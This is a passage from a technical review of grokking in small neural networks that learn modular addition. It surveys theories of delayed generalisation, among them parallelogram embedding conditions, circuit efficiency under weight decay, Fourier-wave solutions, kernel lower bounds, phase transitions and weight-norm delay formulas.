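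Pracher and colleagues measured the kernel of a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 97 from half of the pairs. They averaged its entries by label and removed differences in overall size, so that shrinking weights would not count as feature learning. Periodic patterns in the kernel strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already high for much of that time. This kernel would stay constant in ridge regression.

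They also changed the features directly, using 40 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had the same data and starting weights, but for the first 3,000 steps one had an additional penalty that pulled its kernel towards the kernel of a network that had already learned the task. After that, both trained on the same loss. The networks that had the temporary penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, and the others after about 20,200.

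This experiment is good evidence that better features early in training shorten the delay. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause of feature learning, because the penalty altered many Fourier components at once and supplied information from a trained network. It also doesn't show whether features normally improve because of the errors caused by weight decay. Those errors can't be the only cause, since Kumar and colleagues' networks learned features without weight decay. A more direct test would freeze the kernel once a network has fitted its data and continue training with the same λ. If the network still generalised at the usual time, its delay would not depend on learning new features.

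## How much data generalisation needs

In Power and colleagues' experiments, slightly less data made generalisation take much longer, and ridge regression doesn't reproduce this. In two simplified theories, the network generalises only if it has enough data. In one, the training examples must determine how the network represents the numbers. In the other, there must be enough examples that memorising them is less efficient than learning the rule.

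### Equal sums and parallelograms

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) studies a small network that learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1. The network stores each number k as a trainable vector E_k, called its embedding. To add i and j, it computes E_i + E_j and passes the result to a decoder network, which outputs the answer. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so there are p(p + 1)/2 different pairs.

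Suppose the training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) have the same sum. A decoder that fits both gives the same output at the points E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n. If it never gives the same output at two different points, these points must coincide:

E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n.

The four embeddings then form the corners of a parallelogram. Such conditions matter for generalisation because together they can imply others, including some that involve pairs outside the training data.

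The numbers 0 to 3 are enough to show this. They form ten pairs, and suppose the network trains on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 0 + 3. The equal sums require

E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ and E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂.

The first condition makes the step from E₀ to E₁ equal to the step from E₁ to E₂, and the second makes the step from E₂ to E₃ the same. The embeddings are therefore evenly spaced on a line, E_k = a + kb, so E₁ + E₂ = E₀ + E₃. The decoder's input for the unseen pair 1 + 2 is then the same point that it has learned to label 3.

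Without 2 + 2 in the training set, the second condition disappears and E₃ can lie anywhere. Without 0 + 3, the embeddings still form a line, but the decoder hasn't been trained on any pair with the sum 3, so it can't learn the answer. The pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3 are each the only pair with their sum, so the network can't learn their answers from other pairs. The network therefore needs nine of the ten pairs in its training set to answer all ten correctly.

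### The critical fraction

If k training pairs share a sum, they impose k − 1 conditions. A training set of n pairs with S different sums therefore imposes n − S conditions. Placing p embeddings on an evenly spaced line requires p − 2 independent conditions, because the position a and the spacing b remain free.

For p = 10 there are 55 pairs, and the line requires eight conditions. A random 40% of the pairs, or 22 pairs, contains between 13 and 14 different sums on average, which leaves just over eight conditions. Some of these may follow from the others, so the count is a rough guide. Liu and colleagues calculated the number of independent conditions numerically and found that the probability that the line is forced rises steeply at about 40%. In their training runs, the number of steps needed to form the line also rose steeply near this fraction.

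The 40% figure is specific to p = 10. For large p, the same count gives a fraction of about 4.4/p, which is less than 5% at p = 97. Power and colleagues used larger tables, so the agreement that Liu and colleagues see between their 40% and Power and colleagues' results is probably a coincidence.

Which pairs the training set contains also matters. For p = 10, the ten pairs that add up to 8 or 9 are enough to force the embeddings onto a line, because they make every step between neighbouring embeddings equal. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that reserving a chosen part of the table for testing limited the test accuracy that a trained network could reach, whereas a random training set led to 100%.

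Liu and colleagues write that a unique line would give perfect generalisation, but this is true only if every possible sum also occurs in the training set. For p = 10, that requires at least 27 of the 55 pairs. Modular addition largely avoids this problem because every answer occurs equally often in the table.

### An eigenvalue that sets the learning time

To calculate how fast the line forms, Liu and colleagues treat the embeddings as particles that attract and repel one another. They replace the real training loss with an effective loss,

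ℓ = (average of ‖E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n‖² over the training parallelograms) / Σₖ ‖E_k‖².

The denominator keeps the embeddings from reducing the loss by all shrinking to zero. Gradient flow on ℓ gives

dE/dt = −HE,

apart from a term that rescales all the embeddings together. The matrix H depends only on which parallelograms the training set contains. Two of its eigenvalues are always zero, because moving or stretching the line violates no condition. The third smallest, ν₃, sets the pace. The slowest deviation from a line shrinks as e^(−ν₃t), which takes about 1/(ην₃) steps. If ν₃ is also zero, some deviation never shrinks and the network doesn't fully generalise.

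In the example with four numbers, suppose the squared lengths of the embeddings add up to 1. Then ν₃ is zero with only one condition and 2 with the two conditions above. Adding 1 + 2 to the training set supplies the third possible parallelogram and raises ν₃ to 4, so the line forms twice as fast as with two conditions. For p = 10, ν₃ also increases on average with the amount of data, and trained networks needed fewer steps when it was larger. The agreement was only qualitative, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the missing decoder.

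The theory derives where the embeddings must end up if the decoder fits the data and separates all points, but it assumes that they get there by descending the effective loss. It doesn't model how long the network takes to fit the training data, so it predicts when the network generalises but not the delay between fitting and generalising. Trained networks usually formed fewer parallelograms than their data implied, so the derived end point is also an idealisation.

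The conditions don't carry over directly to modular addition, where p equal steps must lead back to the starting point. Each step would have to be zero, so all the embeddings would coincide. The networks Liu and colleagues trained on this task arranged the embeddings in a circle instead. On a circle, pairs with equal sums give points on the same line through the centre but at different distances from it, so the decoder has to map different points to the same answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may need another measure of distance for such cases.

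### Four outcomes of training

Whether generalisation is late depends on how fast the decoder learns compared with the embeddings. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay and sorted the runs into four phases.

| Phase | 90% training accuracy within 100,000 steps | 90% validation accuracy within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
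| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

With weak weight decay, a decoder that learns quickly can fit the training pairs before the embeddings form any structure, which leads to memorisation. With strong weight decay, it can't fit even the training pairs. Grokking occurs at settings between those that produce comprehension and those that produce memorisation, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to poor tuning.

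The same four phases appeared in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 and in a network trained on MNIST digits. Some weight decay on the decoder made the transformer generalise much faster. With strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and without the delay.

The boundaries depend on the chosen cut-offs. Power and colleagues' division run would count as memorisation, because its test accuracy had barely improved by step 100,000.

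Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, extended the particle picture to learning relations in graphs. Their model of interacting particles reproduces the transition between generalisation and overfitting that occurs as the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder change. They also found that generalisation requires a decoder that is neither too weak nor too powerful.

### Two mechanisms under weight decay

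Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, assume that a network can learn the rule from the training data and ask when it will do so instead of memorising the data. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that produces the network's outputs. In their account, a network can fit its data with a memorising circuit, which it learns quickly, or with a generalising circuit, which it learns slowly. One circuit is more efficient than another if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce logits of the same size.

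Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits, and P_G and P_M the norms they need at strength 1. Both produce the same logits on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on w_G + w_M. Because the outputs of a q-layer network without biases grow as the q-th power of its weights, Varma and colleagues assume that a circuit of strength w has norm w^(1/q)P, which makes the weight-decay penalty

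(λ/2)(w_G^(2/q) P_G² + w_M^(2/q) P_M²).

If q is below 2, this penalty is smallest for a given total strength when

w_G/w_M = (P_M/P_G)^(2q/(2−q)).

Both circuits then survive, and the more efficient one is stronger. If q is 2 or more, concentrating all the strength in the more efficient circuit minimises the penalty.

Varma and colleagues simulated the model with q = 1.2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2. With these values, the formula gives a generalising circuit that ends up eight times as strong as the memorising one. The generalising circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500, and the test loss fell late. The test loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell without delay when both circuits learned at the same speed.

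The length of the delay is an input to this model. Each circuit's strength is the product of two trained factors, like the useful coefficient in Gning and Dohmatob's classifier. Varma and colleagues started one factor of the generalising circuit at 0.005 and the corresponding factor of the memorising circuit at 1. They list why generalising circuits develop more slowly as an open question.

### The critical dataset size

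The amount of data enters through P_M. If a network already predicts a new training example correctly, it can fit the example without changing. If it predicts the example wrongly, it needs additional weight to fit it. The norm P_G should therefore stay constant as the number of examples n grows, while P_M increases. The critical dataset size n_crit is the point at which

P_M(n_crit) = P_G.

If each memorised example added the same amount c to P_M², for instance, n_crit would be P_G²/c. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit above n_crit and the memorising circuit below it. Varma and colleagues don't derive how fast P_M grows, so their theory predicts that a critical size can exist but doesn't predict its value.

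The critical dataset size does not depend on the weight decay strength λ, because λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, however, stronger weight decay increases the number of examples needed to generalise.

Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about efficiency by training one-layer transformers with AdamW on addition modulo 113, whose table has 12,769 entries. They trained on random labels to get memorising networks, and on a large part of the table to get generalising ones. For logits of a given size, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed level. Both norms varied considerably between random initialisations.

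### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network which has generalised should stop generalising if it continues training on fewer than n_crit examples, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained transformers on the whole addition table and then continued on a small part of it. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell to nearly zero when that part was below a certain size. The curves for different values of λ almost coincided, as predicted, and the transition point was also independent of λ on most of nine other tasks. Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory, because removing examples adds no information that could overwrite the rule.

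Near n_crit, both circuits might survive and produce a late rise to partial test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Read literally, the theory rules out semi-grokking for networks with a hidden layer, for which q is at least 2.

Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six runs ended with clear partial generalisation, one of them at 83% test accuracy, but some of these might have improved with more training. A run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that such a network finds a series of increasingly efficient circuits. The plateau can't be explained by a lack of information in the training data, because the same 1,532 examples were later enough for perfect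 accuracy.

The two experiments also give different critical sizes. Ungrokking ended at a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach this accuracy. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues found that at small dataset sizes, networks that started from a generalising solution ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from random weights had not found the best available solution. They conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept.

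A network needs a certain amount of data to keep a generalising circuit, and more to learn one in the available time. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) calls Varma and colleagues' critical size the mechanistic counterpart of the data threshold it measures, but a threshold measured from random initialisation may be considerably higher than the critical size.

### Thresholds measured since 2025

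*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) puts the critical size for modular addition and subtraction at about 25% of the table and describes generalisation below it as impossible. But its runs lasted at most 30,000 iterations, and Varma and colleagues' network generalised perfectly from 12% of the table after 18 million epochs. The 25% is therefore a threshold for generalising within a limited time.

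Singh and colleagues' main result supports this reading. They trained a transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised, then used its output probabilities as additional targets for a new network learning arithmetic modulo 107. This technique, called distillation, let the new network generalise from 20% of the table, while networks trained without it failed to generalise. Distillation worked even without weight decay, and the weight norm rose throughout training. Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of the efficiency theory is that it doesn't cover generalisation without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent itself is similarly biased towards efficient circuits.

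The threshold also depends on the modulus. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) found the smallest fraction of the addition table that was enough for all five random starts to reach 100% test accuracy.

| Modulus | Fraction of the table | Training pairs | Training pairs per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33% | 728 | 15 |
| 79 | 25% | 1,560 | 20 |
| 113 | 23% | 2,936 | 26 |
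| 211 | 20% | 8,904 | 42 |

The fraction falls as the modulus grows, but much more slowly than the 1/p that counting parallelogram conditions suggests for ordinary addition. The paper cautions that four moduli are too few to establish the shape of the decline, and that the values apply to one architecture, optimiser and training length. (Theorems on the number of examples that modular addition requires address a different question, since they don't depend on a particular run.)

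*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found the same tendency in ReLU networks trained on 30% of the table. The networks failed to reach near-perfect accuracy at modulus 61, with about 1,116 training pairs, but exceeded 99% at all six larger moduli tested, from 73 to 149.

Above the threshold, more data doesn't always speed up generalisation, although it does on average in Liu and colleagues' theory. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) describes a "sweet spot" in algorithmic learning. It also cites experiments on parity in which networks generalised from small training sets but failed to learn a larger one in the allotted time.

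A network can also lose the ability to generalise without any change in its data. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) trained a network on MNIST without weight decay for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the weight norm kept growing. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this collapse from ungrokking, which requires a smaller training set. Varma and colleagues explain ungrokking by weight decay.

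## Modular addition solved on paper

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a one-line trigonometric formula for the weights of a two-layer network that solves modular addition. Later work examines how much data training needs before it can favour such solutions, and why it reaches them late.

### Waves with matched phases

The network has N hidden units and no biases. It receives a and b as one-hot vectors, so hidden unit j simply adds a weight uⱼ(a) selected by a and a weight vⱼ(b) selected by b. It squares the sum and passes it on, and the score for a candidate answer c is

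f_c(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ(c) (uⱼ(a) + vⱼ(b))².

Gromov makes every set of weights a wave around the circle of p numbers:

uⱼ(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ), vⱼ(b) = cos(2πkb/p + ψ), wⱼ(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ).

Each unit has its own whole-number frequency k and its own phases φ and ψ. The phase of its output wave must equal φ + ψ.

Call the three angles A, B and C. Squaring the hidden unit's input gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

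Only cos(A + B) depends on a and b through their sum. Multiplying it by the output weight gives

cos(A + B) cos C = ½cos(A + B − C) + ½cos(A + B + C).

The phases cancel in A + B − C, leaving ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This term equals ½ for every unit if c is the right answer. If c is wrong, it varies with k and sums to zero over a full set of frequencies.

All the other terms keep a phase that differs from unit to unit. When the phases are random, these terms partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about √N, while the right answer has a score of N/2. A network of 400 units therefore has a peak of 200 above noise of about 20. Extra units repeat the same frequencies with other phases, which improves the cancellation but adds no new features.

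Evenly spaced phases make the cancellation exact. For p = 3, only the frequency k = 1 is needed, and six units are enough, with φ = 0°, 60°, …, 300° and ψ = 4φ. The table shows the calculation for 1 + 1.

| φ | cos A | cos B | Squared sum | Weight to answer 0 | Weight to answer 1 | Weight to answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −½ | −½ | 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 60° | −1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
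| 120° | −½ | −½ | 1 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| 180° | ½ | −½ | 0 | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| 240° | 1 | 1 | 4 | −½ | −½ | 1 |
| 300° | ½ | −½ | 0 | ½ | −1 | ½ |

Multiplying each squared sum by its output weights and adding the results gives 3 for answer 2 and −1.5 for answers 0 and 1. The other eight pairs also give 3 for the right answer and −1.5 for each wrong one.

For p = 5 there are two frequencies. Six units with k = 1 give the right answer a score of 3, its two neighbours 0.9 and the other two answers −2.4. Six units with k = 2 also give the right answer a score of 3, but the neighbours now get −2.4 and the other two 0.9. Together the twelve units give the right answer 6 and every other answer −1.5. One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, and the second widens the margin from 2.1 to 7.5.

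The same construction solves any task of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p, such as a² + b², if f₁(a) and f₂(b) replace a and b inside the waves. Gromov had no solution for multiplication, but relabelling the non-zero numbers by their exponents turns it into addition, because every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. No such trick is known for x³ + xy² + y, on which Power and colleagues' transformers never generalised. Gromov's network stayed below 1% test accuracy on an equivalent polynomial when trained on 90% of the table.

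### Do trained networks use these weights?

Gromov trained the network on 49% of the table for p = 97, using plain gradient descent on the squared error without regularisation. The network grokked, and its test loss peaked just before test accuracy rose. The trained weights were approximately periodic, and the output phases were close to φ + ψ, and closer with AdamW. Gromov also measured how strongly each unit's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. In a run with AdamW, this concentration grew from the start of training, grew faster while test accuracy was rising, and kept growing after accuracy reached 100%. At the end of training it was still below the value for pure waves.

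In a footnote to *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues write that in their experience gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution, but they give no details. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that a network that adds four numbers modulo 11 has weights qualitatively similar to Gromov's formula. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence in transformers of an algorithm built from Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. Periodic weights therefore seem to be common, but the exact formula is an idealisation.

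The shape of the wave also depends on the activation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* tested hand-built networks over 40 random seeds. Cosine input weights gave the highest accuracy with quadratic units, but square waves did better with ReLU units.

A theorem by Morwani and colleagues explains why waves are a natural end point. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, if a quadratic network with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units has the largest possible margin on the complete table, then all its units are single-frequency cosines with matched phases, and together they use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The margin is relative to a special norm of the weights, not the Euclidean norm that weight decay penalises. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on the whole table, so there are no unseen entries to generalise to.

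### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Mohamadi and colleagues ask how much of the addition table a network needs to generalise, first with its initial features and then with better ones. They use Gromov's architecture. In the regression version of the task, the input is a triple (a, b, c) and the target is p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise, which gives p³ possible examples. The classification version has p² possible examples, the pairs (a, b).

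Independent random starting weights don't encode the order of the numbers. If we relabel the numbers in the training set, gradient descent learns the relabelled function equally well, on average over starting weights. The network's initial kernel has the same symmetry, so it can do no better on addition than on a randomly relabelled addition table.

After training on n examples, a kernel method can only output combinations of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which do not depend on the labels. Apart from their average value, the relabelled targets are spread evenly over a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions, so the n functions can capture at most a share n/(p − 1)³ of the targets' variance on average. Training on a tenth of all triples therefore removes only about a tenth of the squared error, the same as a lookup table of the training examples would.

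Mohamadi and colleagues prove that when the training set contains less than some constant fraction of all p³ triples, the expected test loss is at least half the loss of always predicting zero. The same holds in classification below a constant fraction of all p² pairs. Both results apply only to squared error, and a classifier could give the right answer far too small a score and still rank it first. The paper leaves a bound on accuracy open.

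The initial kernel can nevertheless fit a training set of n random triples if the network has about n/p hidden units, up to a logarithmic factor. One should therefore expect early fitting without generalisation on this task, whatever the details of the architecture.

### What small weights can learn

Once the features can change, far fewer examples are enough, provided that the network fits them with small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues measure weight size by R, the largest absolute value of any weight. They chose R because an earlier theorem shows that full-batch AdamW can only converge to stationary points of the training loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value.

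Suppose that a network with N hidden units fits n triples exactly. With high probability its test loss is then at most of order

R⁶N²p ln³n / n.

To see how small R can be, they construct an exact solution from Fourier waves with 8p hidden units and no weight above 1. Making m copies of every unit multiplies the output by m. Since the output is cubic in the weights, one can undo this by shrinking every weight by a factor of m^(1/3). With N units, R can therefore be about (8p/N)^(1/3), and R⁶N² is about 64p² for any width. Always predicting zero has a loss of p, so the relative loss is at most of order

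p² ln³n / n.

A little more than p² of the p³ triples are enough. For classification, a different argument, based on the margin, gives a test error of order √(p^(5/3)/n), again up to logarithms.

| Task | Possible examples | Needed by a fixed kernel | Enough with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | a constant fraction of p³ | about p² |
| Classification | p² | a constant fraction of p² | about p^(5/3) |

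Grokking can occur between the values in the last two columns. In this range, the network can fit its training data with the initial kernel but has a large test loss, while a solution with small weights would generalise. The range widens as p grows. This supports the view that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich training, and it links the early failure to generalise to the symmetry of the task.

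For classification, the fraction of the table that suffices falls as p^(−1/3), from 28% at p = 47 to 17% at p = 211. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* measured thresholds that decline at a similar rate. But the theorem only gives an upper bound, with unknown constants and logarithmic factors, so the match may be a coincidence.

The evidence that training reaches a solution with small weights is experimental. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent with a very small penalty on the largest weight. The networks generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with p. In both two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, the kernel hardly changed until the networks fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, but the networks took longer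 to generalise.

The paper also concludes that with enough data, gradient descent will eventually find a generalising solution. The theorem it relies on only guarantees that the weights approach a KKT point, which may have a poor margin. The theorem also concerns the Euclidean norm, whereas the bound on test error uses the largest weight. The paper therefore does not prove convergence to a generalising solution. Its bounds also do not predict how long the delay lasts, because they do not include training time.

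### Grokking as a first-order phase transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares the change of features to vapour condensing into water. In a first-order phase transition, a gradual change in outside conditions makes one stable state more favourable than another, and the system jumps to it without passing through a continuous series of intermediate states. The two states can also coexist, like droplets in vapour.

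Their theory describes the distribution that the weights settle into when the network is trained with random noise added to the gradient. It does not describe how the weights change during training. The settled distribution equals a Bayesian posterior (the probability of each weight setting given the data) with a normal prior on the weights and label noise of variance σ². The transition depends on σ², the number of examples and the width. Lowering σ² has a similar effect to adding data.

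For modular addition, symmetry reduces the problem to one variable per frequency. Let z be the squared amplitude of a wave of frequency k in a hidden unit's input weights. The probability of z is proportional to e^(−pS(z)), where up to constant factors

S(z) = z − gρ²z² + κz³.

The first term penalises larger weights. The second reflects the improvement in predictions, where ρ is the share of the target the network has not yet learned and g is proportional to 1/σ⁴. The third comes from an additional penalty on large weights.

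S has a minimum at z = 0, where the unit does not respond to the frequency. If gρ² is large enough, S has a second minimum at a positive z. The two minima are equally deep when gρ² = 2√κ, and the second is then at z = 1/√κ. A unit's wave therefore jumps from zero to a definite size instead of growing gradually. This wave corresponds to the cosines in Gromov's solution.

The units do not all switch at once, because each unit that switches reduces ρ, which lowers the benefit of switching for the others. In the resulting mixed state, some units carry waves, others still encode nothing about the task, and gρ² stays near its critical value. As σ² falls further, more units switch and ρ falls roughly in proportion to σ². For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed state begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the network's error falls by about 30% between those values.

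The theory predicts abrupt changes in single units but a continuous, if rapid, fall in the network's error. The error curve should bend more sharply at the start of this fall as the network grows. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this sharpening on another task, using ensembles of 200 networks that learned a linear rule with a small cubic term. Their smallest networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, compared with about 500,000 for the corresponding infinitely wide network, because they could find the relevant direction from the linear part and reuse it.

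The calculation leaves out both the delay and the gap between training and test error that define grokking. It has no training time. For modular addition it also uses all p² pairs, and its approximations remove the gap. The units at z = 0 represent a network without useful features, but the equations do not describe memorisation. A first-order transition could in principle explain a delay, because a system can stay in its old state long after a better one exists, as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Rubin and colleagues do not calculate this waiting time.

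### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues reproduced grokking on modular arithmetic with an algorithm that has no hidden units, no learning rate and no weight decay. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes this algorithm, the recursive feature machine, which repeats three steps:

1. It fits the training data exactly with the kernel K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)², where M starts as the identity matrix.
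2. It computes G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ from the fitted function f. The gradients are with respect to the input, so G is large in the directions that affect the output most.
3. It replaces M by the square root of G.

With p = 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss barely changed for about eight rounds, then accuracy jumped to 100% within a few more. Training loss was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the jump. The loss on the correct answer alone showed the same delay and sudden change, which rules out an artefact of the accuracy measure or of averaging over 61 outputs.

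The matrix M changed steadily from the beginning. Its off-diagonal blocks became circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place. If the numbers are placed around a circle, each entry in such a block depends only on the distance between two of them. Mallinar and colleagues measured the remaining deviation from this pattern, and it fell almost linearly while the test loss was flat.

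They then transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices. An ordinary kernel machine generalised on the transformed inputs without feature learning. A neural network trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, with little delay, but did not reach that accuracy in 3,000 epochs on the original inputs.

These results are consistent with the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues. In the first round, M treats all numbers alike, so the bound applies, and the machine fails on new pairs. Later rounds use a kernel learned from the labels, which the bound does not cover. The bound also does not cover the transformed inputs, because they contain the circular order of the numbers.

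The Fourier transform turns every circulant matrix into a diagonal one, so Fourier waves appear here too. Mallinar and colleagues prove that with suitable circulant matrices, the kernel machine computes modular subtraction exactly by multiplying Fourier transforms, and the argument for addition is the same. The proof requires the complete table and a separate matrix for each answer, whereas the algorithm trains on part of the table with a single matrix. The extension of the result to this case is a conjecture.

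The recursive feature machine groks without weight decay, a falling weight norm or gradient descent on weights, so grokking requires none of them. It also groks without the small training errors that drive feature learning in the theory of Pracher and colleagues. Like neural networks, it improves its features slowly, but there is no formula for how many rounds this takes.

### Why gradient descent produces waves

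*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives the waves from the equations of training. It studies two-layer networks trained on the squared error to predict the product of two elements of a group. A group is a set with an invertible operation, such as addition modulo p or the composition of permutations.

At first the output layer fits the data using the random features of the hidden layer. Let F contain the hidden activations on the n training examples and Y the labels, both with their means removed. For a wide network and small λ, the gradient that then reaches the hidden layer is approximately proportional to

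(λ/(Nn)) YYᵀF.

Each column of this matrix depends on only one hidden unit, so the units learn independently. Every unit moves uphill on the same energy function,

E = ½‖Yᵀs‖²,

where s lists the unit's activations on the training examples. The energy is high when the activations correlate strongly with the answers.

For quadratic units and the full addition table, the energy E is proportional to the sum of U_kV_k over all non-zero frequencies k, where U_k and V_k are the squared amplitudes of frequency k in the two sets of input weights. If the total size of the weights is fixed, splitting them evenly between two frequencies halves the energy, so every local maximum has a single frequency. When p is odd, all these maxima are equally high, and a unit's starting weights determine which one it reaches.

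Tian proves the corresponding result for groups in general, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. Further theorems show that when the units interact later in training, those with similar activations push each other apart. They also show that once the network has learned some features, the gradient shifts towards the missing ones. This helps explain why a trained network ends up with many frequencies even though each unit climbs the same energy function.

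The factor λ in the gradient implies that features form at a rate proportional to weight decay, which again suggests a delay of order 1/(ηλ). In Tian's experiments with p = 71 and 40% of the table, networks grokked at λ = 0.0002 and failed to grok at λ = 0. Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay, so this gradient can't be the only source of features. The gradient at the start of training could be another, because Tian's equations show that it is also briefly useful before the output layer has fitted the data. Initialising the output weights to zero removes the noise from this early gradient. This sped up feature learning, by up to a factor of ten in deeper networks.

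The amount of data affects the shape of the energy function. According to Tian, enough examples keep the generalising maxima stable, while too few produce maxima that do not generalise, and the predicted boundary between the two cases fits the experiments well.

The theorems cover separate stages of training and make different assumptions. The list of maxima assumes quadratic units, the full table and weights of fixed length. The independence of the units assumes a network that is wide, but not so wide that its features stop changing. Together, the theorems do not prove that gradient descent, started from random weights and trained on part of the table, produces a network that generalises, nor do they bound how long this would take.

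*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies gradient flow on a problem related to modular addition. In terms of frequencies, modular addition becomes a three-dimensional array with ones where all three indices are equal and zeros elsewhere. Each hidden unit contributes a product of three vectors, and training has to build the array from these products. This target is simple enough to allow explicit solutions.

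## Tests of the delay formulas on trained transformers

In ridge regression, the generalisation time is a logarithm divided by ηλ. In three papers published between March and June 2026, one research group tested whether similar formulas hold for small networks that learn modular arithmetic. The results support the factor 1/(ηλ) fairly well when the network and its data stay the same. They give much less support to the logarithm, which has to account for everything else that affects the generalisation time.

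### A threshold for the weight norm

Liu and colleagues' account, in which a network generalises once weight decay has shrunk its weights to a critical norm, gives a similar formula for nonlinear networks. If one neglects the small gradient that remains after fitting, the squared norm V = ‖θ‖² falls as e^(−2ηλt). Writing V_fit for its value at the fitting time and V_c for the critical value gives

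delay = ln(V_fit/V_c) / (2ηλ).

At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a network whose squared norm has to fall tenfold would need about 1,150 steps.

The critical norm is a hypothesis, since shrinking the weights of a nonlinear network need not change its predictions.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proves upper and lower bounds of this form for gradient descent with weight decay. The bounds are on the time the norm takes to fall, and the paper assumes the test loss stays high until then. It also takes ηλ as the nominal decay rate of the squared norm, although the rate is 2ηλ if every weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ. The paper measured a rate of 1.41ηλ under AdamW and interprets this as AdamW speeding up the decay by 41%, but it is about 30% slower than 2ηλ.

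### The sweep over weight decay

The March experiments trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten runs at each value of λ. To test the formula, the paper multiplies each delay by λ and divides it by ln(V_fit/V_post), where V_post is the squared norm after generalisation. If the formula holds, the result should be the same at every λ.

| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean generalisation time (steps) | Rescaled delay |
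|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The runs at λ = 0.01 and below lasted only 15,000 steps, so their failure to generalise does not show that weak decay prevents generalisation. The delay at λ = 0.1 was about 12,000 steps. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, it would be about 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and over a million at λ = 0.001.

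At λ = 2, V was about 600 both at the fitting time and afterwards, so the formula predicts almost no delay. Yet the three successful runs took longer to generalise than any run with weaker decay. They may also have fitted their data late, in which case the delay could have been short.

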